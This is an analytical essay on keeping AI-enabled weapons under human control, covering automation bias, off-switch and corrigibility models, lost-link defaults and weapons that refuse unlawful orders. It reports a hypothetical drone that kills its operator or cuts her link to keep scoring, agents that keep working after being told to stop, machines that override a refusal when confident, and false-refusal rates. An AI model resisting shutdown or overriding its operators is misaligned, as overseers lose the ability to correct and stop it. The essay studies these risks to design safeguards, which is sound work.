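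The story is a better argument for human approval as a source of accountability. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. But a human decision does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. Nearly seven months after the Minab strike, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility for it.

A fair comparison would give the same targets to people alone, to a machine alone and to people working with the machine, all under combat conditions, and then check their decisions against what the targets actually were. No army has published one. The results would probably differ by task, since recognising a tank in an open field is much easier to automate than deciding whether a man with a shovel is a farmer.

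### What makes approval more than a signature

An approver needs enough time, but time helps little without the information needed to judge the target. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, yet they still deferred to a robot whose advice was random because the image no longer showed the mark they needed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on people reading pathology images, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it worsened the bias's effect on accuracy. The aircraft experiments shortened the time and hid parts of the aircraft together, so they can't show the effect of time alone.

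There is better evidence for giving the person who approves an attack independent information. The cadets resisted bad advice when they could check it against the picture, and the Minab case suggests what can happen when nobody looks at a picture. More detail from the same system is not independent information. It made the Israeli participants as willing to trust software as people, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable.

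The way software presents targets can also make a human's review of them less reliable. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers shuffled a computer's ranked list of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners still spent more time on whichever print came first. An officer who gets a ranked list of targets may also spend more time on the first one.

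Warning people that an AI can be wrong seems to be a weak safeguard. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was wrong about one type of pattern. On that type, people who had been warned made errors 32 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people who had not been warned and 4 per cent for people who had no AI. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the error rates were 15 per cent with a warning and 24 per cent without one.

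Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. This may not be enough for decisions to kill, because most participants in their own study reversed their answers when the robot disagreed, even though they had committed to those answers before it spoke.

The power to say no is the least tested. Participants in these experiments faced no consequences for rejecting advice, whereas an officer may have a commander who wants more strikes, and there may be a record of how many she has turned down. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with whole teams to study the effect of such procedures.

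One easy safeguard would be to have someone argue against each attack. In Tossell's study, 28 of the 30 cadets who had followed the first recommendation changed their decisions again when the same adviser recommended protecting civilians. But this may only show that people follow whatever they heard last, in which case the order of the arguments would matter.

The condition on the number of cases may be the hardest to meet. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot attack every target. In his example, a human team identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system identifies 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If the team is wrong about 10 per cent of its targets and the AI about 1 per cent, the team makes 10 mistakes a year and the AI about 180. Approval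 of each target could therefore make each attack safer while the total number of wrongful attacks rises.

The experiments gave people between 10 and 50 cases, so they provide little evidence about wartime workloads. In the war against Iran, US and Israeli forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Tired reviewers may also be less aware of their own mistakes. A study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, found that fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms.

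Armies could measure in peacetime how well human reviewers catch mistaken targets. Airports already test their security staff by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A headquarters could similarly put known false targets into its training lists and compare how many its officers catch when they review 20 targets a day and when they review 200.

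## How can a weapon be built to stop when told to?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone trained to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. He said the drone scored points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. Because the operator sometimes refused an attack, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

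No such test took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* reports that after the story spread, Hamilton told the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's notice that the idea came from outside the military, but the notice doesn't name a source. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he had taken it for the kind of "what if" exercise officials work through around a table.

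The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and we can check the reasoning behind it with simple arithmetic.

### Why a refusal can become an obstacle

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for anything else. It finds ten sites, and the operator approves six. The drone scores 60 if it obeys, but 100 if it silences the operator and attacks all ten. Software that searches for the highest-scoring plan will silence the operator if it can, even though nobody programmed it to be hostile to her or to want to survive.

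A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator lowers that plan's score to 50, which is worse than the score for obeying. But destroying the communication tower still scores 100. The designer would have to think of every way to silence the operator and set a penalty for each, because the software could use any that she missed.

Hamilton's story leaves out whether the drone may attack when it hears nothing from the operator. If it needs a yes before each attack, it gains nothing by silencing the operator, because no more approvals will arrive. The plan works only if the drone may attack without an answer, as under a veto, or if it can change its own rules, a possibility that The War Zone raised. Requiring consent removes the drone's incentive to silence the operator, but it still has an incentive to win approvals by sending the operator misleading pictures. The War Zone also asked why the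 trainers had deducted points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives another hypothetical case, in which commanders try to recall an autonomous unit as a crisis calms down. The unit's software treats the recall as contradicting its objective to "defend at all costs" and keeps operating. Both cases require software that can plan ahead and treat the operator's instructions as an obstacle to work around. A tracker that only steers a drone towards a marked tank doesn't do this. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some current AI agents have continued a task after being told to stop, though clearer instructions have largely prevented this.

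### The off-switch game

One proposed remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that aims to maximise value for a person but doesn't know exactly what she values. The robot can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

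Let U be the unknown value of the action to her. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

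The gain from letting the person decide is never negative. Whatever the action's value U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than the value of acting at once or of switching off. The gain is positive whenever the robot's information leaves open whether the action is good or bad. The robot then has an incentive to keep its off switch working, because the person's decision gives it new information.

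Suppose a drone's target has a 0.9 probability of being an enemy tank and a 0.1 probability of being something the drone should not hit. A strike is worth +10 in the first case and −50 in the second. Firing at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Asking a person who is always right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, since she stops every bad strike.

If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, she blocks some good strikes and lets through some bad ones. Asking is then worth 9 × (1 − e) − 5 × e, or 9 − 14e, which is more than 4 when e is below about 0.36. Even a fairly unreliable person is therefore worth asking.

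Waiting also gives the target time to escape. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 7.6 when the target stays put. Asking is still better until the chance of escape reaches about 47 per cent, because 7.6 × 0.53 is about 4, the value of firing without asking. A parked tank will usually still be there after a short wait, but the example favours firing without asking at an anti-ship missile five seconds away, because the chance to hit it will be gone.

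The formula assumes that the person pressing the off switch has good reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. A robot that is certain of a person's preferences will wait for that person's decision only if it also thinks the person never makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes.

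Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty about what the human wants makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The researchers also warn that if the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way, it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

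A more basic limit is that the robot must already be trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. Hamilton's imaginary drone was trying to score points, so uncertainty about the operator's wishes would not have made it wait. In the worked example, the drone asks only because someone entered the −50. If the designers had given it no way to count harm to civilians, it would have calculated no loss from firing.

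### When the machine is sure that the person is wrong

A robot of this kind treats an order as evidence about what the person wants. In the terms used earlier, it treats every order as a request. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that correctly infers her preferences and acts on them does better on average than one that always obeys, but only because it sometimes disobeys. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders it would have chosen to carry out anyway.

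The strike example shows how this could happen in a weapon. Suppose again that the person errs 10 per cent of the time:

| Machine's confidence that the strike is good | Value of firing at once | Value of asking and obeying | Value of firing after she says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 7.6 | −20 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 8.9 | +5 |

At 90 per cent confidence, the machine asks the operator and obeys if she refuses, because her refusal tells it that the strike is much more likely to be bad. At 99 per cent, it prefers not to ask. If she says no anyway, it calculates that she has probably made one of her occasional mistakes, and it fires. With these numbers, the machine stops deferring to her at about 98 per cent confidence.

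The machine would be right to fire if its confidence were accurate, but a sensor can assign high confidence to a cardboard decoy. If the strike is actually good only 90 per cent of the time, the overconfident machine averages 4 per strike instead of the 7.6 it could get by asking. It also ignores the person just when she has noticed something it missed.

A machine can also misread orders because its model of the officer's preferences leaves something out. The officer might tell the drone over the valley not to attack the vehicle by the bridge because captured soldiers are inside. If the software has no way to represent prisoners, her order will look like a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features in the model make the robot more obedient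 than necessary, but the robot still does well. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience, at least until they have better models.

They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its own model would have led it to follow a person's first order. If that rate is well below 100 per cent, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. For a weapon this check would be weak, because an uneventful trial might not include the rare order to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that would pass a similar check and still be unsafe. Its software can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it rates its own predictions of the person as perfect and takes the bad action every time.

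Even a machine with the right goal may have reason not to wait for a perfectly rational person, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, use an example about deleting computer files. The person knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows whether a piece of code was written for the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

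| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to refuse on the old system and accept on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only when the code is new. Mistakes with old code do little harm, and when the assistant waits, the person can infer that the code is new.

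A drone and its officer are often in a similar position, since the drone has a close view of the vehicle and the officer has reports from other units. Garber and colleagues show that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. Sending all the drone's observations is therefore better than sending only "tank, 95 per cent". But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the machine's best policy less deferential. Their model also assumes that asking the person has no downside, which is seldom true in combat.

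### Hard limits and what they cost

The alternative is to make the stop command work whatever the machine calculates. Carey's case for this begins with programming errors. In his example, one machine in ten has a sign error that makes it count a large loss as a gain. Half of those machines then take an action that loses 50, whatever the person orders. This happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the machine's good outcomes can make up for.

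An ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the same faulty calculation makes the machine ignore it. If the designers instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can order a safe task worth 1 and switch off any machine that does something else. Nine machines in ten then do the task and score 1, the faulty ones are switched off and score 0, and the average is 0.9.

The hard-coded stop works only if the machine can't avoid it. In a later version of Carey's example, the faulty machine finds a route where the shutdown command is unavailable, and the losses return. He therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and a main system that has no incentive to remove or damage it.

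On a weapon, such a module could sit between the targeting computer and the firing circuit, so that a stop order cuts the circuit and the computer cannot override it. The key that blocks all launches on an Aegis ship works in roughly this way.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds the limit into the machine's software, using five separate scores. Deferring to the person has the greatest weight, followed in order by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He sets the weights so that even the best possible result on the task can't outweigh a failure to defer.

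This requires a ceiling on the task score. If the designers cap the score for any attack at 10, a penalty of 11 for disobedience is enough to outweigh it. When the machine has to learn the scores from data, Nayebi's guarantee becomes a limit on the probability of failure, and that limit rises as the learning errors grow.

Nayebi also proves that obedience and good results are independent. A machine can obey every stop command and still do more harm than good, or disobey and do good overall. To get both, he assumes that the person always stops the machine when stopping is better, and that the stopped state is not itself harmful. Neither assumption is safe for weapons, because people who approve attacks miss errors, and a ship's crew may die if its gun stops as a missile arrives.

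A weapon with a hard limit also stops when the command is a mistake. In the strike example, a person who errs 10 per cent of the time calls off 9 good strikes in every 100, which lowers the average value of a strike by 0.9. An enemy may also try to send a false stop command. Encryption makes this harder, but then a unit that is missing codes, as the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was, can't stop its own weapon.

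Another approach is to train a machine so that its choices don't favor staying switched on for a longer or shorter time. Thorstad argues that this carries a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In his simple example game, an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins, while an agent trained to be neutral about the game's length presses it only about half the time. A drone trained this way would have no reason to resist a shutdown, but it might also do little to avoid being shot down. Thorstad thinks researchers should establish how common resistance to shutdown is before they decide whether the added safety is worth the lost performance.

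For most weapons, a hard stop outside the targeting software seems the better choice. It has no drawback until someone uses it. A unit that wrongly calls off an attack on a parked tank can often attack again later, but nobody can undo a strike on a vehicle full of prisoners. The argument is weaker for a ship's last line of defence, but designers can make an accidental stop less likely, for instance with a guarded switch, and still leave the final decision to the crew.

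### A link, enough time and someone who notices

A weapon can obey a stop command only if the command reaches it. Makers of loitering munitions often advertise a "wave-off" function that lets the operator call off an attack, but it needs a radio link, and jamming is usually worst near the target.

The command also has to arrive in time. If a drone flies at 25 metres a second and its video lags by two seconds, it is 50 metres closer to the target than the picture shows. It covers almost 40 metres more if the operator takes a second and a half to react. She can't stop the drone in roughly the last 90 metres, even if the link works and the drone can turn away instantly. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) argues that operators need guidelines on when to override an attack, which would at least save them from working this out in the last few seconds.

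Finally, someone has to realise that the weapon should stop. The Patriot crews could abort a missile in flight, but that didn't help a tactical director who didn't know he had just caused a launch. A weapon could make such mistakes easier to catch by announcing clearly what it is about to attack and how long the operator has to stop the attack.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

In the off-switch game a refusal is informative because the person chose it. A jammed link tells the machine nothing about whether the strike is good. In the example, the machine that is 90 per cent confident puts the value of firing at −20 after a refusal, but after losing the link it is back at 4 and would fire. Designers and commanders therefore have to decide beforehand what the weapon will do when it can't hear from anyone. There are four common defaults:

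| Default | What the weapon does | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Breaks off the attack and lands, crashes somewhere safe or disarms | Civilians may be near, or the attack can wait | An enemy can protect himself with a jammer |
| Return | Flies back to a chosen point | The weapon is reusable and can still navigate | It may bring a live warhead back to its own side |
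| Loiter | Circles or hovers until the link comes back | Interruptions are short | It may run out of power or be easy to shoot down |
| Continue | Carries on with its last instructions | A person has just chosen the target | Nobody can call it off |

Each default is an order that someone gives before she can see the situation it covers. It would belong in the advance control directive that Devitt proposes.

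Ordinary drones already need a plan for losing their control link. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a study guide for pilots, says drones typically respond by hovering, returning home or landing automatically. A companion guide recommends that the plan include a route, altitudes, places to circle and points for ending the flight if the drone can't be recovered. In 2012 George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made it harder for air traffic controllers to predict what a drone would do. Soldiers who operate several kinds of armed drone could face the same difficulty.

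DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from the manual for the Evo Tactical drone, warns that by default the aircraft continues its mission if it loses communication, because operators may deliberately fly it in radio silence. Other settings can trigger a parachute or switch off the motors. If the pilot has paused the drone in mid-air and disabled the failsafe, it holds its position if the link is lost, and the pilot can't give it new commands.

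Stopping can also be dangerous. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. A flying drone that switches off its motors over a town will fall on it, so "stop attacking" and "stop moving" should be separate commands.

Continuing an attack after jamming cuts the link, as some Ukrainian drones do, is easiest to justify when the pilot marked a particular tank a few seconds earlier, because he chose that target and little is likely to have changed. If the tracker loses the tank, the drone should abort, because the pilot approved an attack only on that tank. Continuing is harder to justify for a drone that is searching a valley for two hours, because it could make several new attacks that nobody can prevent. A sensible default would let a weapon finish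 an attack on a target that a person has chosen but not begin another one without a link, unless its commander had specifically accepted that risk.

Designers must also decide what happens when the link comes back. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli considers a loitering munition that loses its link and satellite navigation, correctly stops attacking, and then receives one good position update. If the software immediately restores its permission to fire, an enemy who switches a jammer on and off can influence when the weapon attacks.

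Oktenli proposes that a weapon lose permission to attack as soon as a required condition fails but regain it slowly. Regaining it might require several seconds of good data, confirmation from a second sensor or new input from the operator. The right rule would depend on the weapon, since a defensive gun under mass attack can't wait as long as a munition circling near civilians.

An enemy could jam continuously to create an area where the weapon never fires. Oktenli replies that a weapon without permission to attack can still navigate, track a target, relay information or return to base, and that some kinds of target could remain open to attack if several onboard sensors agree. This makes jamming less useful to the enemy, but tanks protected by a good enough jammer would still survive. A commander who finds that unacceptable can choose a less restrictive default, but she should do so before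 launch, when she can still consider who else may be in the valley.

Oktenli's article describes a test that an army could run, though it offers no test results. Testers would jam the weapon on and off and record what its software permits it to do at each moment. They could then see whether a brief gap in the jamming is enough to let it fire.

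## Should a weapon be able to refuse an order to fire?

A weapon should probably be able to refuse an order to fire when its sensors detect a clear reason not to, such as a red cross on the target's roof, as long as a named person can overrule it. "Refuse" means only that the software withholds the firing signal after receiving a valid order. Such a weapon could prevent some crimes and a larger number of mistakes. But it wouldn't do everything a human subordinate can, because soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law allows them to kill.

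### The soldier's duty to disobey

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and a court martial can punish them if they don't. But an order rarely excuses a crime. Under article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a crime on orders has a defence only if he had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. The statute counts every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, which leaves the defence mainly for war crimes.

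The word "manifestly" protects soldiers who cannot investigate their orders. A private ordered to shoot prisoners must refuse. If he is ordered to shell a farmhouse that headquarters calls a command post, he can usually presume the order is lawful.

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), compared how armed forces describe this duty. American and British manuals mostly tell soldiers to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. Canada's code describes a manifestly unlawful act as one that would shock the conscience of any reasonable person. Germany goes further and tells its soldiers not to obey orders that violate human dignity or are of no use to the service.

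Courts have also differed on whether soldiers may refuse orders. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he believed the war was illegal. A US military court would not let him argue this, and he left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a software project that might have supported the same war. It did so because German law protects freedom of conscience. A company that sold both armies a weapon able to refuse orders would have to decide which country's rule to program.

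The duty still applies when an order is based on a machine's output. Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that soldiers need ways to question that output before they act, such as a second look from the air. Otherwise the duty gives little protection against bad data. An order to strike the school in Minab would not have looked unlawful to someone who had seen only the old database entry that listed it as a military site.

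### When the subordinate is a machine

If a commander orders a gun crew to shell a crowded market, any member of the crew might refuse, warn somebody or testify later. The commander doesn't need a crew's cooperation if software carries out whatever an authorised user enters, though he can still face trial after the attack.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would get those users into trouble. They point out that a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Replacing those people with AI henchmen would remove much of that obstacle. *Law-Following AI* is mainly about agents that do office work on computers, but it includes flying military drones among the jobs a government might give them.

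Machines also lack some of the weaknesses that make people obey bad orders. Grimal and Pollard mention fear of a court martial, loyalty to the group and fear of looking like a coward. Without these, a machine that checks orders might refuse a plainly criminal one more reliably than a frightened young soldier would, but only if its designers foresaw the crime and its sensors can recognise it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

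The best-known design for such a machine is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who described it in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out:

1. Before the mission, people load two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the law of war, such as a ban on attacking a protected site. Obligations come from the mission's orders and rules of engagement, and describe what the robot is supposed to attack.
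2. When the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor turns the sensor data into statements, such as "the target is a truck" or "the target is inside a cemetery".
3. It checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. If none applies, it looks for an obligation that calls for the attack. If it finds none, it blocks the attack anyway, so the robot never fires merely because nothing forbids it.
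5. It compares the available weapons and firing positions, looking for a combination that will destroy the target without excessive harm to civilians. If there isn't one, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack passes every check, the governor gives permission to fire.

The operator can overrule the governor, either by cancelling an attack it has allowed or by going ahead with one it has blocked. Before she goes ahead with a blocked attack, the system tells her which constraint blocked it, and she has to accept responsibility explicitly. The system records her decision. She would find it hard to claim later that she did not know why the attack might be unlawful, and under article 33 a soldier who knew that an order was unlawful cannot use it as a defence.

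Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it in simulation. In one scenario, based on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked it from firing. In another, the drone found a convoy, and the governor calculated how to attack it with limited damage to the surroundings.

These tests showed that the governor's logic works when its inputs are right. The simulation supplied the facts about each scene, so the governor did not have to identify a funeral from blurred video. Identifying the scene is the harder problem, and a governor that misclassifies mourners as an infantry platoon will approve the attack.

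### Other tests for an order

Grimal and Pollard propose a broader set of checks. The machine first authenticates the order. It then assesses whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. Next it compares the order with treaties, customary law and the army's own rules, which are often stricter than the law. It keeps running these checks until the attack is over.

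If the order fails a check, the machine can respond in three ways. It can report the problem and let the commander give a similar order. It can reject the order but accept similar ones later. In the most serious cases, it can reject the order and block similar ones.

They also want the machine to reject a lawful order that stems from human error, including one given out of revenge or fear. This goes too far, because an angry officer can still be right to order an attack on a tank, and it's hard to see how software would reliably read her motives from a radio message.

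Grimal and Pollard compare their scheme to an anti-stall system, which lowers an aircraft's nose when the pilot has raised it dangerously far. They acknowledge in a footnote about the 2019 grounding of Boeing's 737 Max that such systems can also be dangerous. In two crashes that killed 346 people, an automatic system pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and the pilots failed to overcome it. A weapon that can overrule its crew needs more than one source of information and an override that the crew knows how to use.

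In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed a more general list of conditions for a robot to check before accepting an instruction. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to, and can do it now given its other goals. It also checks whether the speaker has the authority to oblige it and whether the task would break a rule. In a demonstration, a person told a small robot to walk forward off the edge of a table. The robot refused because walking off was unsafe, but it obeyed after the person promised to catch it.

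If a weapon gives its reason for refusing, people can correct a misunderstanding. When an armed drone reports that it won't fire because it sees a bus, the officer can tell it that soldiers have just boarded the bus, or realise that she has the wrong vehicle. But the small robot took the person's word, and if a drone did the same, an officer determined to attack could lie to it that soldiers had boarded a bus full of civilians. The record of who said what is therefore an important part of the safeguard.

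### AI that follows the law

Engineers have to translate the law into constraints before Arkin's governor can apply it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current AI models can read laws and look up cases themselves, so this translation is no longer the only option. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to act illegally even when their users order them to. Under American law, human agents such as employees already have no duty to carry out unlawful instructions.

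They contrast two attitudes to the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks the law. Hart described people who accept a legal rule as a standard for their own conduct. The drone that merely subtracted 8 points for disobeying its officer resembles the bad man. A law-following machine would instead treat the law as a hard limit.

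In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a government should verify that an AI agent obeys the law, even when told not to, before giving it power. Testers could check a weapon by mixing unlawful orders into a simulated operation and counting how many the weapon carries out. They would also need to count the lawful orders it refuses.

The proposal doesn't settle how a machine should decide what the law requires when the answer is unclear. A machine that relies on its own reading may reach a conclusion that no court would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but it would have little precedent to work from, because most decisions about targets involve rules that seldom come before a court. The US president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require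 machines that would sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations.

Many laws depend on what a person intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts like intent do not transfer easily to AI systems. A weapon that checks orders would also have to work out what its commander knows and intends. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) are not meant to state a consensus.

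### What could go wrong

The most obvious objection is that commanders need reliable weapons. If a platoon crosses open ground because it expects covering fire and the guns refuse, soldiers may die. Even a low rate of false refusals would matter, because most orders are lawful. Suppose a force gives 1,000 orders to fire and 10 of them are unlawful. Software that stops 9 of the 10 but also refuses 5 per cent of the lawful orders will refuse about 59 orders, about 50 of them by mistake. Officers would soon learn to override it without reading the reason it gave. If it refused only 0.5 per cent of the lawful orders, it would make about 5 mistaken refusals and 9 correct ones, and officers would have good reason to check each refusal before overriding it.

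An enemy could also trigger refusals on purpose. If a red crescent stops the weapon from firing, the enemy can paint one on an ammunition truck. Misusing the emblem is illegal, but that won't deter everyone. Human soldiers face such tricks too, but they don't all respond in the same way, whereas a trick that worked on one copy of a weapon's software would work on every copy until someone updated it.

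The machine may also misjudge the law, especially where the law requires a comparison. An attack that is expected to kill civilians can still be lawful if their deaths would not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A drone may detect the civilians better than the officer can, but it may have no information that enemy commanders are directing a division by radio from the building. It would be safest to let the drone refuse only on the basis of things it can detect reliably, such as a person with raised hands or a vehicle that doesn't match the order. It should report other possible problems to the officer and leave the judgment of military advantage to her.

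### Refusing to fire and firing without an order

The power to refuse an order is very different from the power to start an attack. If a weapon can only refuse, an attack happens only when a person orders it and the software doesn't block it. If the software blocks an attack by mistake, the person can still override it, use another weapon or wait. If a weapon attacks by mistake without an order, there may be nobody who can correct it.

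The difference shrinks when people will die if the weapon holds fire. Suppose a ship's officer orders a gun to fire at an object that the software considers 90 per cent likely to be a missile and 10 per cent likely to be a small plane with two people aboard. If a missile would kill 40 sailors, an average of 36 people would die if the gun refused and 0.2 if it fired, so it should obey. If the object might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, firing would kill 29 people on average, which is still fewer than 36. But if the chance that the object is a missile rather than an airliner falls below about 88 per cent, refusing is better.

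Wrongly refusing to fire isn't always safer than wrongly firing. In a last-ditch defence against missiles, the software should warn the crew and obey unless it has strong evidence that the object carries people. For an attack on a truck that the unit can find again tomorrow, it makes sense for the software to hold fire until someone has dealt with the warning.

None of this justifies letting a weapon decide on its own to fire in order to save lives. A commander who wants a gun to protect a hospital from incoming rockets can give it standing permission to shoot them down. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers. His act was brave and humane, but a machine able to do the same could also fire on its own side because of a sensor fault.

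### Mercy within the law

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that there would be a strong reason to keep a human in control even if a weapon refused every unlawful order and never made a mistake. They deliberately assume that autonomous weapons can follow the law of war at least as well as people do.

Their argument starts from the fact that the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never requires it. They recall George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War, in which an enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked like a fellow creature and no longer like a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories and observed that the rules of war allow soldiers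 to kill a man who is bathing or smoking a cigarette.

To Shany and Shereshevsky, Orwell's ability to choose is what matters, whatever his reason. They say a soldier may hold fire out of compassion or "sheer whim", and the person in his sights can hope that he will. They consider this part of human dignity, because people need to believe their lives are not settled in advance. An autonomous weapon removes the choice once someone has launched it.

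They also argue that restraint keeps war from becoming total, because armies have never attacked every target that the law allows. Machines that always attacked every lawful target could make war far more destructive without breaking any rules. Arkin's governor shows how this could happen, because it turns the law's permission to attack into a requirement. The robot fires if no prohibition applies, the harm to civilians isn't excessive and the mission's rules call for an attack.

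However, how much of the law's permission a weapon uses depends on its owner. A commander can forbid attacks on retreating soldiers, or on anyone at all, even where the law would allow them. The machine then attacks every target she permits, which may be far fewer than the law permits. But she can't foresee a case like the man with the trousers.

Military discipline also limits the human choice that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect. The law of war did not require Orwell to shoot, but an officer could have ordered him to, and a soldier who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison. A soldier is freest to show mercy when he has permission to fire but no order to attack a particular person, which is also the situation in which an autonomous weapon would replace him.

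Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. They would require a strong case that a weapon improves compliance with the law enough to make up for the lost choice. They find some support for a duty of human control in the law of war's principle of humanity, and stronger support in the human right to life, but concede that states may not agree.

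They do not extend the argument to decision-support software, because a person can still reject a recommendation, even if she usually accepts it. This seems too generous. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name in a database can formally refuse, but she does not see a man holding up his trousers, as Orwell did. A drone pilot watching live video is much closer to Orwell's position, even if software steers the drone.

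### Dignity and idealised soldiers

Other writers object more directly to machines killing people. As Shany and Shereshevsky report, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon treats its victim as an object to be destroyed, and that the victim cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that justice requires human judgment and that nobody can delegate that judgment to an automated process. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus emphasises that a person can always put the gun down out of pity.

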